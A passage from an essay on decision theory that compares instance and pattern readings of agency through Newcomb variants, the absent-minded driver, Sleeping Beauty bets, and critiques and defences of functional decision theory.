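As with Dr Evil, the pattern reading adds up what the uncertain chooser averages, so its figure of $999,000 is twice the uncertain chooser's $499,500. Cooper and colleagues describe the underlying difference, which is that an uncertain causal agent influences either the act or the prediction, while an agent who chooses for the whole algorithm influences both. The pattern reading also answers Carlsmith's point about selfishness, because on that reading the real chooser's money is mine even if I am also the simulation. But an FDT agent who knows she is the real chooser and cares about nobody else also takes one box.

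Neal denies that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always make the same choice. He imagines a predictor that runs three simulations, each with its own source of randomness, and goes by the majority. If every instance takes one box with probability *m*, the real chooser can expect

$$1{,}000{,}000\,(3m^2 - 2m^3) + 1{,}000\,(1-m)$$

The best value of *m* is about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. So the instances do slightly better with a small chance of acting differently.

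Soares can accept this result. If each instance rolls dice to decide and the dice land differently, the instances then have different inputs and become different people. Until then, they all settle on the same *m*, which is the choice they share on the pattern reading.

The three simulations also reveal a weakness in the argument from uncertainty. Suppose you don't know which of the four choosers you are, and you think that each of the others will take one box with probability *m*. By Neal's formula, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by

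$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2m(1-m)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1{,}000 \;=\; 1{,}500{,}000\,m(1-m) - 250$$

If you are a simulation, 2*m*(1 − *m*) is the chance that the other two simulations disagree and your vote decides the majority. If you are sure that all the others will take both boxes, *m* is 0 and your vote can't change the prediction. Under CDT, you should then take both as well. Everyone reasons the same way, so the closed box stays empty and the real chooser gets $1,000. The best policy is consistent with CDT, but so is this one, even though all four choosers want the real one to be rich.

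This can't happen with a single simulation, because one-boxing is better whatever you believe about the other chooser. On the pattern reading, it can't happen with three simulations either, because all the votes are yours, so under CDT you compare $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing.

### Rooms that your answer fills

In the cases so far, the instances existed whatever they chose. Nesov thought of the agent as the algorithm because this isn't always true. In one of his examples, a grandfather decides to have children only if he predicts that his grandchildren will take one box. In another, you are inside the closed box with the million, and you would never have existed if you were going to take both boxes.

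Nesov also describes five distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside. Copies of one agent in these rooms write an integer on a blackboard, and a room contains a copy only if its number is within 1 of that integer.

| Integer | Occupied rooms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 |
| 7 | none |

Suppose a sponsor gives $100 for every occupied room to a charity that all the copies support. Each copy knows that what it writes on its blackboard can't change which rooms are occupied, so CDT on the instance reading ranks the integers equally. But the charity gets $300 if the algorithm returns 2, 3 or 4, and nothing if it returns 7.

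Nesov's preference for the algorithm makes sense here. It would be odd to say that the copy in room 2 controls the copy in room 4 when the number they write determines whether room 4 contains a copy. And if the algorithm returns 7, no copy in any room writes 7.

This is a problem for Soares's pattern reading as well as for the instance reading. Suppose "you" refers to everything that runs your algorithm. Then you are in three rooms if the answer is 3 and in none if it is 7, and in the second case it isn't clear who chose 7. The algorithm could still have 7 as its output, but an algorithm is only a type and can't act.

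One way out is to ask how the organisers knew which rooms to fill, since they must have worked out in advance what the copies would write. If they ran a full simulation, at least one instance existed whatever the answer was, and by Soares's rule it could affect the rooms because the rooms were filled later. If they used a shortcut that simulated nobody, there may have been no one to choose the 7.

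Identifying with the algorithm also leaves Nesov to work out which algorithm you are and which instances are running it. He warns that thinking too much can leave you running a different algorithm from some of them. For example, if you keep deliberating past the point where the predictor's calculation stopped, you may no longer be running what the predictor ran.

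## The absent-minded driver

In Nesov's example, the agent's answer determined how many rooms held a copy. The absent-minded driver is an older problem with the same feature, but it involves only one person, whose earlier and later selves want the same thing. It therefore avoids the disputes about personal identity and selfishness that complicated the simulated predictor. The only question is how much of his own behaviour the driver settles with a single choice.

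Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this while still in the bar.

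### The plan made at the bar

The driver can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by tossing a biased coin afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

$$V(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope of this function is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin is nearly as good, with an expected payoff of 1.25.

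Over nine typical trips with the best plan, the driver leaves at the first exit three times, gets home twice and ends up at the motel four times. The payoffs add up to 12, or 4/3 per trip.

Tossing a coin rarely helps someone who has no opponent to surprise. Piccione and Rubinstein repeat John Isbell's 1957 proof that tossing coins along the way can beat every fixed plan only if the chooser can face the same choice twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

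### Second thoughts at an exit

Suppose first that the driver has no coin, so he has planned to continue. He reaches an exit, as he knew he would. For all he can tell, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Continuing is worth only 1, so he now wants to leave. But if he is the kind of driver who leaves, he can't have passed an exit already, so this must be the first exit and he should continue.

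Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because two sensible principles conflict. One is that you should stick to a good plan if neither your information nor your preferences have changed. The other is that you should always maximise your expected payoff given what you now believe.

The conflict seems to remain when he has a coin. Let *q* be the probability with which he expects himself to continue at any exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction *q* of trips, so his credence that he is at the first is

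$$\frac{1}{1+q}$$

In the nine trips above, he arrives at the first exit nine times and at the second six times, so this credence is 9/15, or 0.6.

Aumann, Hart and Perry show in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) that this credence gives the right answer for bets available at every exit, which suggests that the credence is not the mistake. Suppose the car continues with probability 1/2 at each exit, and at each exit it reaches, a passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At an exit, the passenger's credences are 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second, so the chance of winning is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A ticket is then worth about $33, and a passenger who always buys gains $5 per trip on average. A single ticket bought at the start would lose $5 on average.

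### One exit or both

The driver also has to decide what his choice controls. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. They argue that he determines his action only at the exit where he is, "not at the other intersection", so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given.

Suppose he continues with probability *p* here and *q* at the other exit. If this is the first exit, continuing takes him to the second, where he can expect 4(1 − *q*) + *q* = 4 − 3*q*. If this is the second exit, he can expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

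$$U(p,q) = \frac{1}{1+q}\,p(4-3q) + \frac{q}{1+q}\,(4-3p) = \frac{4p+4q-6pq}{1+q}$$

and its slope in *p* is

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial p} = \frac{4-6q}{1+q}$$

*The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008) attributes the same payoff formula to Aumann, Hart and Perry. If *q* is below 2/3, the slope is positive and the driver should certainly continue. If *q* is above 2/3, he should certainly leave. Both results contradict what he expected of himself. Only *q* = 2/3 is stable, because once he expects it he has no reason to depart from it, so he keeps to the plan he made at the bar.

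Now suppose that his choice sets his behaviour at both exits but that his credence about where he is stays at 1/(1 + *q*). If this is the first exit, he expects 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did at the bar. If it is the second, he expects 4 − 3*p*. Then

$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{1+q}\,(4p-3p^2) + \frac{q}{1+q}\,(4-3p), \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial p} = \frac{4-6p-3q}{1+q}$$

A stable choice must have *p* = *q*, so 4 − 9*p* = 0 and *p* = 4/9. Back at the bar, this would be worth 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same figure, which they state as leaving with probability 5/9. (Their original paper and their later reply to critics each swap "exit" and "continue" once, which can confuse anyone checking the numbers.)

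We can see the mistake by separating the effects of continuing slightly more often at each exit. At the first exit, continuing instead of leaving gains 4 − 3*q*. At the second, it loses 3, but the driver only gets there with probability *q*, so the expected loss is 3*q*. The net effect is 4 − 3*q* − 3*q* = 4 − 6*q*, the same slope he had to set to zero at the bar.

The driver who controls only the present exit counts the gain when he considers being at the first exit and the loss when he considers being at the second. The driver who controls both exits counts the loss twice. He foresees it when he considers being at the first exit, and he counts it again when he considers being at the second:

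$$(4-3q) - 3q - 3q = 4-9q$$

Because he exaggerates the cost of continuing, he leaves too often.

He could try to correct this by letting his credence change with his choice, making it 1/(1 + *p*). His expected payoff is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. Some philosophers defend this answer because the driver learns from seeing an exit that he hasn't left the highway yet. But a driver who follows it averages only about 1.28 per trip. As a commenter pointed out on Wei Dai's 2009 forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the formula still double-counts trips that reach both exits, although each trip pays only once.

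Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT, recommends this. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. In the comments, though, Wei Dai admits to finding it unsatisfying that the driver would then not use the probability of being at the first exit. But the driver needs that probability only for bets like the passenger's, not for choosing *p*.

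### Counting trips instead of exits

Another way to assign the credences comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Schwarz traces to the same paper by Piccione and Rubinstein. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. What credence should she give to heads when she wakes? *Thirders* say 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments a third of the wakings follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake.

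A thirder counts exits, which is how we got 1/(1 + *q*). A halfer gives each complete trip the probability it had at the bar and divides that probability equally among the exits on that trip. The halfer's credence in being at the first exit is then 1 − *q*/2. For a fair coin this is 3/4, compared with the thirder's 2/3.

Schwarz shows that the halfer gets the right answer if his choice sets both exits. For every *p* he considers, the three possible trips have the same probabilities as they had at the bar, so his expected payoff is again 4*p* − 3*p*². But suppose that he thinks he controls only the present exit. The slope of his expected payoff is then

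$$\left(1-\tfrac{q}{2}\right)(4-3q) - \tfrac{3q}{2} = 4 - 6.5q + 1.5q^2$$

which is zero at about *q* = 0.74. This driver continues too often.

| What he counts | What his choice sets | He continues with probability | Worth at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | this exit | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Exits, credence held fixed | both exits | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Exits, credence moving with the choice | both exits | 0.53 | 1.28 |
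| Trips | this exit | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Trips, probabilities moving with the choice | both exits | 2/3 | 1.33 |

How you count instances has to match what you think your choice controls. You can count every exit separately and credit your choice with its effect at one exit, or count each trip once and treat your choice as settling both exits. Neither way of counting is wrong by itself, nor is either view of control.

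The same distinction explains an oddity that Grove and Halpern noticed. At the bar, the driver would accept 4/3 to give up the trip. At an exit, he expects 8/5 and would refuse 4/3, although he always knew he would reach an exit. The payoffs of the nine trips above add up to 12, an average of 4/3 per trip. If we count each payoff once for every exit reached on its trip, the total is 24 over 15 arrivals, an average of 8/5. The better trips reach two exits, so the average over arrivals counts them twice.

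### Where the driver is, and where he isn't

The first row of the table matches the instance reading, and the last row matches the pattern reading. Aumann, Hart and Perry say the driver can't act at the other exit because he isn't there. Soares would say the driver is there too, because the same algorithm runs on the same inputs at both exits. On this view, the driver doesn't need a credence about his location to choose *p*, because he is choosing for every exit he reaches.

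Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced by their critics. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should treat a change of mind now as a single event that gives him no information about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They find both assumptions about control plausible but neither correct in every case. Their question is a good one, but it doesn't justify the 4/9, because a driver who thinks his changes of mind will repeat still has to avoid counting the repetition twice.

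Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, equally likely to come first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as fixed. If both must behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the model also allows one agent always to leave and the other always to continue. The pair then gets home whenever the one who continues comes first, which happens half the time, so the expected payoff is 2. No driver can achieve this, because he would have to know at each exit which of the two agents he was. The instance reading therefore needs the added assumption that all the instances behave alike, which is already part of the pattern reading.

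A driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 values leaving and continuing equally, at 8/5 each. Schwarz asks how he can be sure that he will use 2/3, when nothing he works out at the exit favours it over any other probability. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in effect that he can confirm the plan at the exit but had to choose it at the bar, the only place where he could coordinate his choices at the two exits.

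### Beauty's bets

The same rule about matching applies to Beauty. Suppose that at every waking she can accept a bet that wins *w* dollars if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she wins *w* dollars after heads and loses $2 after tails, so this is a good policy if *w* is more than 2. A causal Beauty thinks she controls only the present waking, while an evidential Beauty treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts at every waking.

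| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | *w*/3 − 2/3: accepts above $2 | *w*/3 − 4/3: accepts above $4 |
| Halfer | *w*/2 − 1/2: accepts above $1 | *w*/2 − 1: accepts above $2 |

The philosopher R. A. Briggs concluded in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that a thirder needs CDT and a halfer needs EDT. The other two combinations are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, a halfer who follows CDT accepts the waking bet at *w* = $1.10. On Sunday, she would also accept a bet that wins $1.60 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads. Together, these bets lose her 40 cents however the coin lands. On heads, she wins $1.10 and loses $1.50, and on tails, she loses $2 and wins $1.60.

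Briggs's result assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, drops this assumption and finds a variant in which followers of EDT lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires her choice to be evidence about what she does in situations where her information is different but "symmetric".

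An invented case shows how this can happen. Beauty always wakes twice, in two rooms of different colours. The colours are white and black, white and grey, or black and grey, each with probability 1/3. In a white or black room, but not in a grey one, she can accept a bet that wins $3 if the two rooms are white and black and loses $4 otherwise.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that the other room is equally likely to be black or grey. If she follows EDT and thinks that accepting here shows she would also accept in a black room, she values the bet at ½ × $6 − ½ × $4 = $1 and accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason. On Sunday, she also takes a bet that loses $6.50 if the pair is white and black and wins $3.50 otherwise, because it gains her about 17 cents on average. She then loses 50 cents whichever pair comes up.

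Once again, she counts only rooms that look like hers when setting her credence, but assumes her choice has effects in a room that looks different. Under CDT she would value the bet in the white room at ½ × $3 − ½ × $4 = −50 cents and decline it. The pattern reading, taken strictly, also avoids the trap, because the white and black rooms supply different inputs, so "you" are in only one of them.

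### When the best plan is stable

The driver's calculation suggests a more general result. When he controls only the present exit and counts exits, his expected gain from continuing instead of leaving is

$$\frac{4-6q}{1+q} = \frac{V'(q)}{N(q)}$$

where *V*′(*q*) is the slope of the plan's value at the bar and *N*(*q*) is the average number of exits he reaches. Since *N* is always positive, the gain at an exit has the same sign as the slope at the bar. At the best plan the slope is zero (or the plan is already at an extreme, with the slope pushing it outwards), so the driver at the exit has no reason to change it.

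Schwarz doubted that this method works beyond special cases. It does work in one case where he thought it would fail, in which the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. The gain from continuing at the first exit is then 3 − 3*q*, and the condition becomes 3 − 6*q* = 0. The stable choice is *q* = 1/2, which is also the best plan, since the value at the bar is now 1 + 3*p* − 3*p*². His other example, in which the driver has no coin, is a more serious problem. No choice is then stable when the driver controls only the present exit, although always continuing is the best plan open to him.

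Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best plan is stable in any finite problem of this kind if the agent can randomise, counts as a thirder does, and changes only the present action. Jessica Taylor proved a related theorem in 2016, summarised in her title, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. A *memoryless* agent chooses, perhaps at random, based only on its present observation. In a *Cartesian* environment, the world responds only to what the agent does, and the agent learns about the world only through its observations. SIA, the self-indication assumption, generalises the thirder's way of counting. The UDT policy is the best plan, and Taylor shows that CDT with SIA credences never gives the agent a reason to depart from it.

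This setting covers a predictor that runs the agent, because we can treat each run as another occasion on which the agent acts. Taylor leaves open how to extend the theorem to a predictor that studies the agent's code without running it.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer covered both ways of counting in *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* (2022). They show that the best plan is consistent with CDT and thirder credences, and also with EDT and a suitable form of halfer credences. The EDT half of the result requires that an act be evidence only about what the agent does with exactly the same information, which rules out the inference from white rooms to black ones. (Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends solutions of Sleeping Beauty to agents who are not identical.)

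These results also assume that the agent's possible situations fall into separate groups, so that if it can't rule out situation 2 when it is in situation 1, it can't rule out situation 1 when it is in situation 2. A real driver might recognise the first exit when he is there but be unsure at the second which one he has reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and finds a case where the best plan is no longer stable. He also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

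### Stable choices that are worse

Taylor's theorem runs in one direction only. The best plan is always stable, but a stable choice may not be the best plan.

Suppose the machines in Oslo and Lima run the same program on identical inputs, and each must print A or B. The owner receives $10 if both print A, $4 if both print B, and nothing if they differ. As before, the program's only goal is to make the owner money. If it assigns probability *p* to the other machine printing A, then printing A has an expected payoff of 10*p* dollars and printing B has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *p*) dollars. So under CDT it prints A if *p* is above 2/7 and B if *p* is below.

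If each machine can also use its own source of randomness, three choices are stable.

| Probability of printing A on each machine | Owner's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 |
| 2/7 | $2.86 |
| 0 | $4.00 |

If each machine is sure that the other will print B, each prints B, and the owner gets $4 when $10 was available. If both machines print A with probability *p*, the owner can expect 10*p*² + 4(1 − *p*)² dollars, which is lowest at *p* = 2/7, the middle row. This is the worst shared plan, but it passes the test of stability because each machine does equally well printing A or B if the other follows it. Any small change in what the machines expect would push them towards one of the other two rows, whereas the plan of printing B withstands small changes.

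Better credences about location can't help the machines, because the payoffs are the same in both cities.

The same trap can arise on the highway if the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving on. A driver who is sure that he always leaves concludes that he must be at the first exit. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1, even though continuing both times would have got him 2.

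This limits the claim that the two readings are equivalent. They agree about small changes to a shared plan, as long as counting matches control, but they can disagree about which of several stable plans to follow. On the pattern reading, printing A means that both machines print A, so even a causal agent compares $10 with $4. On the instance reading, a causal agent needs some reason to expect the other machine to print A. An agreement made before the copying, for example, could provide one, but the agent's decision rule doesn't. As with the twins, EDT and FDT give the same advice on either reading, which is to print A.

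The pattern reading has the same weakness when the inputs differ. Suppose the label in one room reads "1" and the label in the other reads "2", with the same prizes as before. By Soares's account there are now two people. If each expects the other to print B, both print B, and the owner gets $4 again. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a single person in this position, who makes two choices in a row and has forgotten the first when making the second. The worse pair of choices is stable because changing only one of them lowers the payoff. Although nobody is in both rooms, the program has to choose a single policy for both labels to be sure of the $10.

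## Agents who share a decision procedure but not a mind

Carlsmith and his distant squid-person share only a decision procedure, whereas the occupants of the rooms labelled 1 and 2 shared a whole program. Carlsmith felt that he would be controlling the squid-person, and Soares replied that the procedure governs them both.

This reply distinguishes a person from the part of them that makes their decisions. Soares thinks that copies of a whole mind help the imagination, but that in real life people encounter only copies of the decision-making part. He also thinks that sharing that part is enough to make cooperation rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

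### A stag hunt and a drawing

Soares asks Carlsmith to imagine the two of them in one room, playing a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each hunter's share of the stag is worth $10 and a hare is worth $6. Both players recognise the game, do the same arithmetic, reason a little about each other and go for the stag. Soares doubts that Carlsmith would feel he had controlled the other player's choice. They chose alike because they did the same calculation, and being ten light-years apart wouldn't give either of them control over the other.

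The example shows well what a shared procedure feels like, but it doesn't test whether anyone should choose by it. CDT also recommends the stag if the other player is more than 60% likely to hunt it, and two friends may well trust each other that much. The squid-person makes a difference only in a game like the twins', where CDT recommends taking the thousand whatever the player expects the other to do.

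Soares then changes the task so that both players must draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the two pictures have the same content. Exact twins would get the bonus without trying, but Soares expects that he and Carlsmith would fail even if each aimed for the most obvious subject, because what Carlsmith finds funny depends on details of Carlsmith that Soares lacks.

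The contrast is easier to see in symbols. Let *x* be everything an agent observes, *m* everything in the agent's mind, and *s*(*x*) a stripped-down description of the problem, such as a table of payoffs. Then

$$\text{button} = d(s(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{drawing} = g(m, x)$$

Two agents with the same *d* press the same button whenever they reduce their problems to the same *s*(*x*), even if they have different bodies, rooms and memories. Their drawings need not match. A person can also make the choice of button depend on their particular circumstances, as the drawings do. Soares calls this letting your full self "bleed into" your decision, for example by letting the wind on your face determine what you do. Someone who picks a button by counting letters in a childhood memory no longer shares that choice with the squid-person.

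### What Omicron can foresee

Soares gives Omega, the usual predictor in Newcomb's problem, a little sister called Omicron, who can't work out what you'll draw but can easily work out whether you'll take one box. Your whole mind has no earlier instance here, so by Soares's rule for exact copies you can't affect what Omicron put in the box. But he holds that Omicron's accurate reasoning about your decision procedure is an earlier instance of that procedure, and that the procedure can affect whatever comes after that instance.

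Soares therefore says that he, personally, can't control the past. He compares himself to a long calculation that contains a short one. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bet on the result. Later he uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and one of the steps is checking whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet.

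Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controls the output of his algorithm. Soares answered that the algorithm controls *his* output, since he can't make his decision rule prefer two boxes. That is plausible for someone whose rule is settled. Soares concedes that for people still wavering between CDT and its rivals, far more of who they are affects the choice, so for them "me" and "my algorithm" mean nearly the same thing.

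A commenter on his notes pointed out what this implies for people who waver between CDT and FDT. Suppose Omicron knows what each theory recommends but can't tell which you'll adopt. She thinks FDT is 30% likely, so she fills the closed box with probability 30%. If you adopt FDT and take one box, your expected payoff is $300,000, compared with $301,000 for taking both. Adopting FDT gains you nothing, because Omicron's prediction didn't depend on what settled your choice.

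Soares says that anyone who thinks they can overrule their own decision procedure has misidentified it. This may be true, but it makes the procedure harder to identify, and you have to know which part of you will actually decide before you can say who else shares that procedure.

### Twins who can tell themselves apart

Carlsmith's own examples fall between the exact twin and the squid-person. In one, you and your copy wear different hats. In another, the authorities have changed the copy's values, so that you want to create flourishing utopias and it wants to create paperclips. Each of you knows which one you are, so uncertainty about that can't explain why you should cooperate. The different hats may be enough to stop your whiteboards from matching, but Carlsmith expects your choices of button to stay strongly correlated, and he would still send the million.

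The correlation doesn't have to be strong. Let *δ* be the probability that the twin sends if you send, minus the probability that it sends if you take the thousand. Then

$$E(\text{send}) - E(\text{take}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,\delta - 1{,}000$$

so sending is better if *δ* is above 0.1%. The decision theories disagree about what to count in *δ*. CDT sets it to zero, EDT counts all the evidence that your act provides, and FDT counts only what comes from the shared procedure. If you think there is a 5% chance that one procedure settles both choices, and that otherwise the twin's choice has nothing to do with yours, then EDT and FDT both put the advantage of sending at $49,000.

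Some differences in input matter more than a difference in hats. Carlsmith imagines that you see a light signaling that your copy has already chosen, but the copy saw no such light. People who see the light may start to think that the copy's choice is fixed and that they might as well take the money. In the notation above, the light is part of *x*, and the question is whether you leave it out of *s*(*x*). If you also learned *what* the copy chose, you could do the opposite without contradiction, because the copy didn't learn what you chose.

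### When is it the same algorithm?

The formula for the button assumes that we can recognise the same *d* in two agents. Critics of FDT have argued both that it treats procedures as the same in too many cases and that it does so in too few.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that when an FDT agent considers an option, she supposes that FDT itself returns that answer to her problem, and therefore that every FDT agent in history who faced the problem gave the same answer. In his example, Procreation, you know that having a child would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist.

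Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 100, a miserable life with a child 60, and not existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that your father chose by FDT, and suppose that he would have had you if he didn't. Under FDT, having a child is then worth 60 and not having one is worth 100(1 − *q*). If *q* is 50%, not having a child is worth only 50, so an FDT agent has the child. A CDT agent with the same father takes her existence as given, stays childless and gets 100.

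A commenter replied that if the father were certain to choose as you do, the case could never arise, because his own father, and every father before him, would have faced the same problem. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to match yours only probably, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. The case is awkward for Soares's separation of the person from the procedure. The smaller the shared part of the procedure, the more people have it, and an FDT agent then has to weigh how one answer would have affected all their lives.

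Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems stay fixed when we suppose it gives a different answer to this one. If they don't, the theory might recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the second complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a case much like Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians. Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only where you come from. FDT would then presumably treat the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT. Several commenters were happy with this result, since taking one box doesn't change where you come from.

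In his reply to MacAskill, the decision theorist Abram Demski suggested that the connection might be partial. Suppose you are Scottish, and you take two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots grew up with. If your reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too. Suppose also that the predictor fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box. Your *δ* is then 10%, and one-boxing is better by $99,000. If the predictor instead goes by the majority, those 10% may be too few to change it, in which case you should take both.

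Partial connections also help with MacAskill's next objection, that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a physical condition that makes people tend to take one box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the closed box. An agent following FDT takes both boxes. If instead a person looks at the condition, predicts the agent's choice and fills the box accordingly, the agent presumably takes one. But if this person is made gradually less sophisticated, until they hardly understand what they are doing, the agent must at some point switch to taking both. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

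Commenters answered that the best choice often switches suddenly, as when a slight rise in the price of one hotel makes another the better deal. But the two hotels are almost equally good at that point. If a predictor either runs your algorithm or doesn't, the advantage of taking one box jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000. If *δ* varies smoothly, the advantage passes through zero at *δ* = 0.1%, just as the difference in value between the hotels passes through zero. So the reply works only if dependence on a procedure comes in degrees.

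### The calculator with the minus signs

MacAskill's most basic objection is that no physical fact settles which algorithm a thing is running. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours except that it prints a minus sign when ours wouldn't and omits it when ours would. If "−" means there what it means here, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If "−" marks *positive* numbers in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right. A predictor's machine is also just a physical process, so whether it runs your algorithm would depend on how somebody interpreted its symbols.

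One commenter called the two calculators "clearly isomorphic", meaning that a fixed translation converts each one's answers into the other's. If you say "two-box" and your simulation says "deux boîtes", the difference in wording doesn't matter. We choose the translation relevant to the problem and ignore irrelevant differences, such as how much the two machines weigh.

FDT may not need the translation. Suppose the predictor's machine prints R whenever your procedure takes one box, and the predictor fills the closed box after an R. Whether you read the R as "one box" or "two boxes", the money is there if you take one box. Likewise, the foreign calculator's display depends on the same sum as ours, whatever its signs mean.

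But MacAskill expects any account of such dependence to face the same trouble, and he gives a harder example. Most theories of physical computation pair physical states with steps in a program, and a complicated process allows many pairings. The US economy might happen to match your decision procedure under one of them. Supposing that the procedure gave a different answer would then mean supposing that the economy was different, and the economy is irrelevant to a choice between two boxes.

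"Swap the signs" is a short rule that works for every sum, including sums nobody has tried. By contrast, if someone could write down a pairing only after recording what the economy did, we couldn't use it to work out what the economy would have done with another input. This difference only shows where to look for a theory, and MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note until somebody supplies one. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, still describes FDT as too underspecified to give real recommendations, and as giving implausible ones.

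Demski accepts that the problem is serious and that a good theory would have to exclude cases like the economy. He thinks he needs such a theory anyway, because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on what it computes. He also points out that CDT takes its causal diagram as given, just as FDT does with its own diagram, and he isn't sure which would be harder to learn. For example, a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might more easily conclude from its records that it directly controls the other player than that the two run on separate computers.

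### Starting from what both agents know

Nesov thinks we shouldn't begin with two finished algorithms and ask whether they match, because there is no single right way to decide what a decision procedure contains. The procedure can build in a fact as something it already knows, or treat it as an input that its policy responds to. With too few facts built in, it may run out of time or memory to reach a decision, but if it builds in too many, other agents no longer share it. The best compromise also depends on which agents are trying to coordinate.

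Nesov proposes starting from the agents' *common knowledge* of each other, which is what each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. The agents can use this knowledge to build a small decision procedure, which he calls an adjudicator, and let its verdict influence what they do. The adjudicator doesn't belong to either agent. If the agents also have common knowledge of how much influence they allow it, the adjudicator can use that too. Nesov thinks two agents are much more likely to have some common knowledge than to have common knowledge of each other's complete algorithms.

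An invented calculation shows how little influence is needed. Suppose Carlsmith and the squid-person face the twins' buttons. Each follows the adjudicator with probability 10% and otherwise takes the thousand. If the verdict is "send", each can expect

$$0.1 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.9 \times \$1{,}000 = \$100{,}900$$

If the verdict is "take", each gets $1,000.

This clarifies Soares's remark that one procedure governs both players. But the players face the dilemma again when each decides whether to accept the adjudicator. If the squid-person acts the same either way, Carlsmith gains another $100 on average by ignoring the verdict, so a causal agent would ignore it. Common knowledge is also hard to establish across ten light-years. Two players who have never communicated would each have to infer from general considerations that the other exists, what situation the other faces and how the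 other thinks.

### What would look different

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have proposed a theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that formally answers the question of which computations a world runs. Kosoy explained it in an interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set. According to Kosoy, such agents behave more or less as FDT recommends in problems with predictors.

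A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical history of the world, which is a member of a set Φ, and the outputs of all programs, which together form a member of a set Γ. The agent can be unsure about both, and the two are usually linked. If your computer is about to display the result of a program, you may not know the result or what the screen will show, but you know that they will match.

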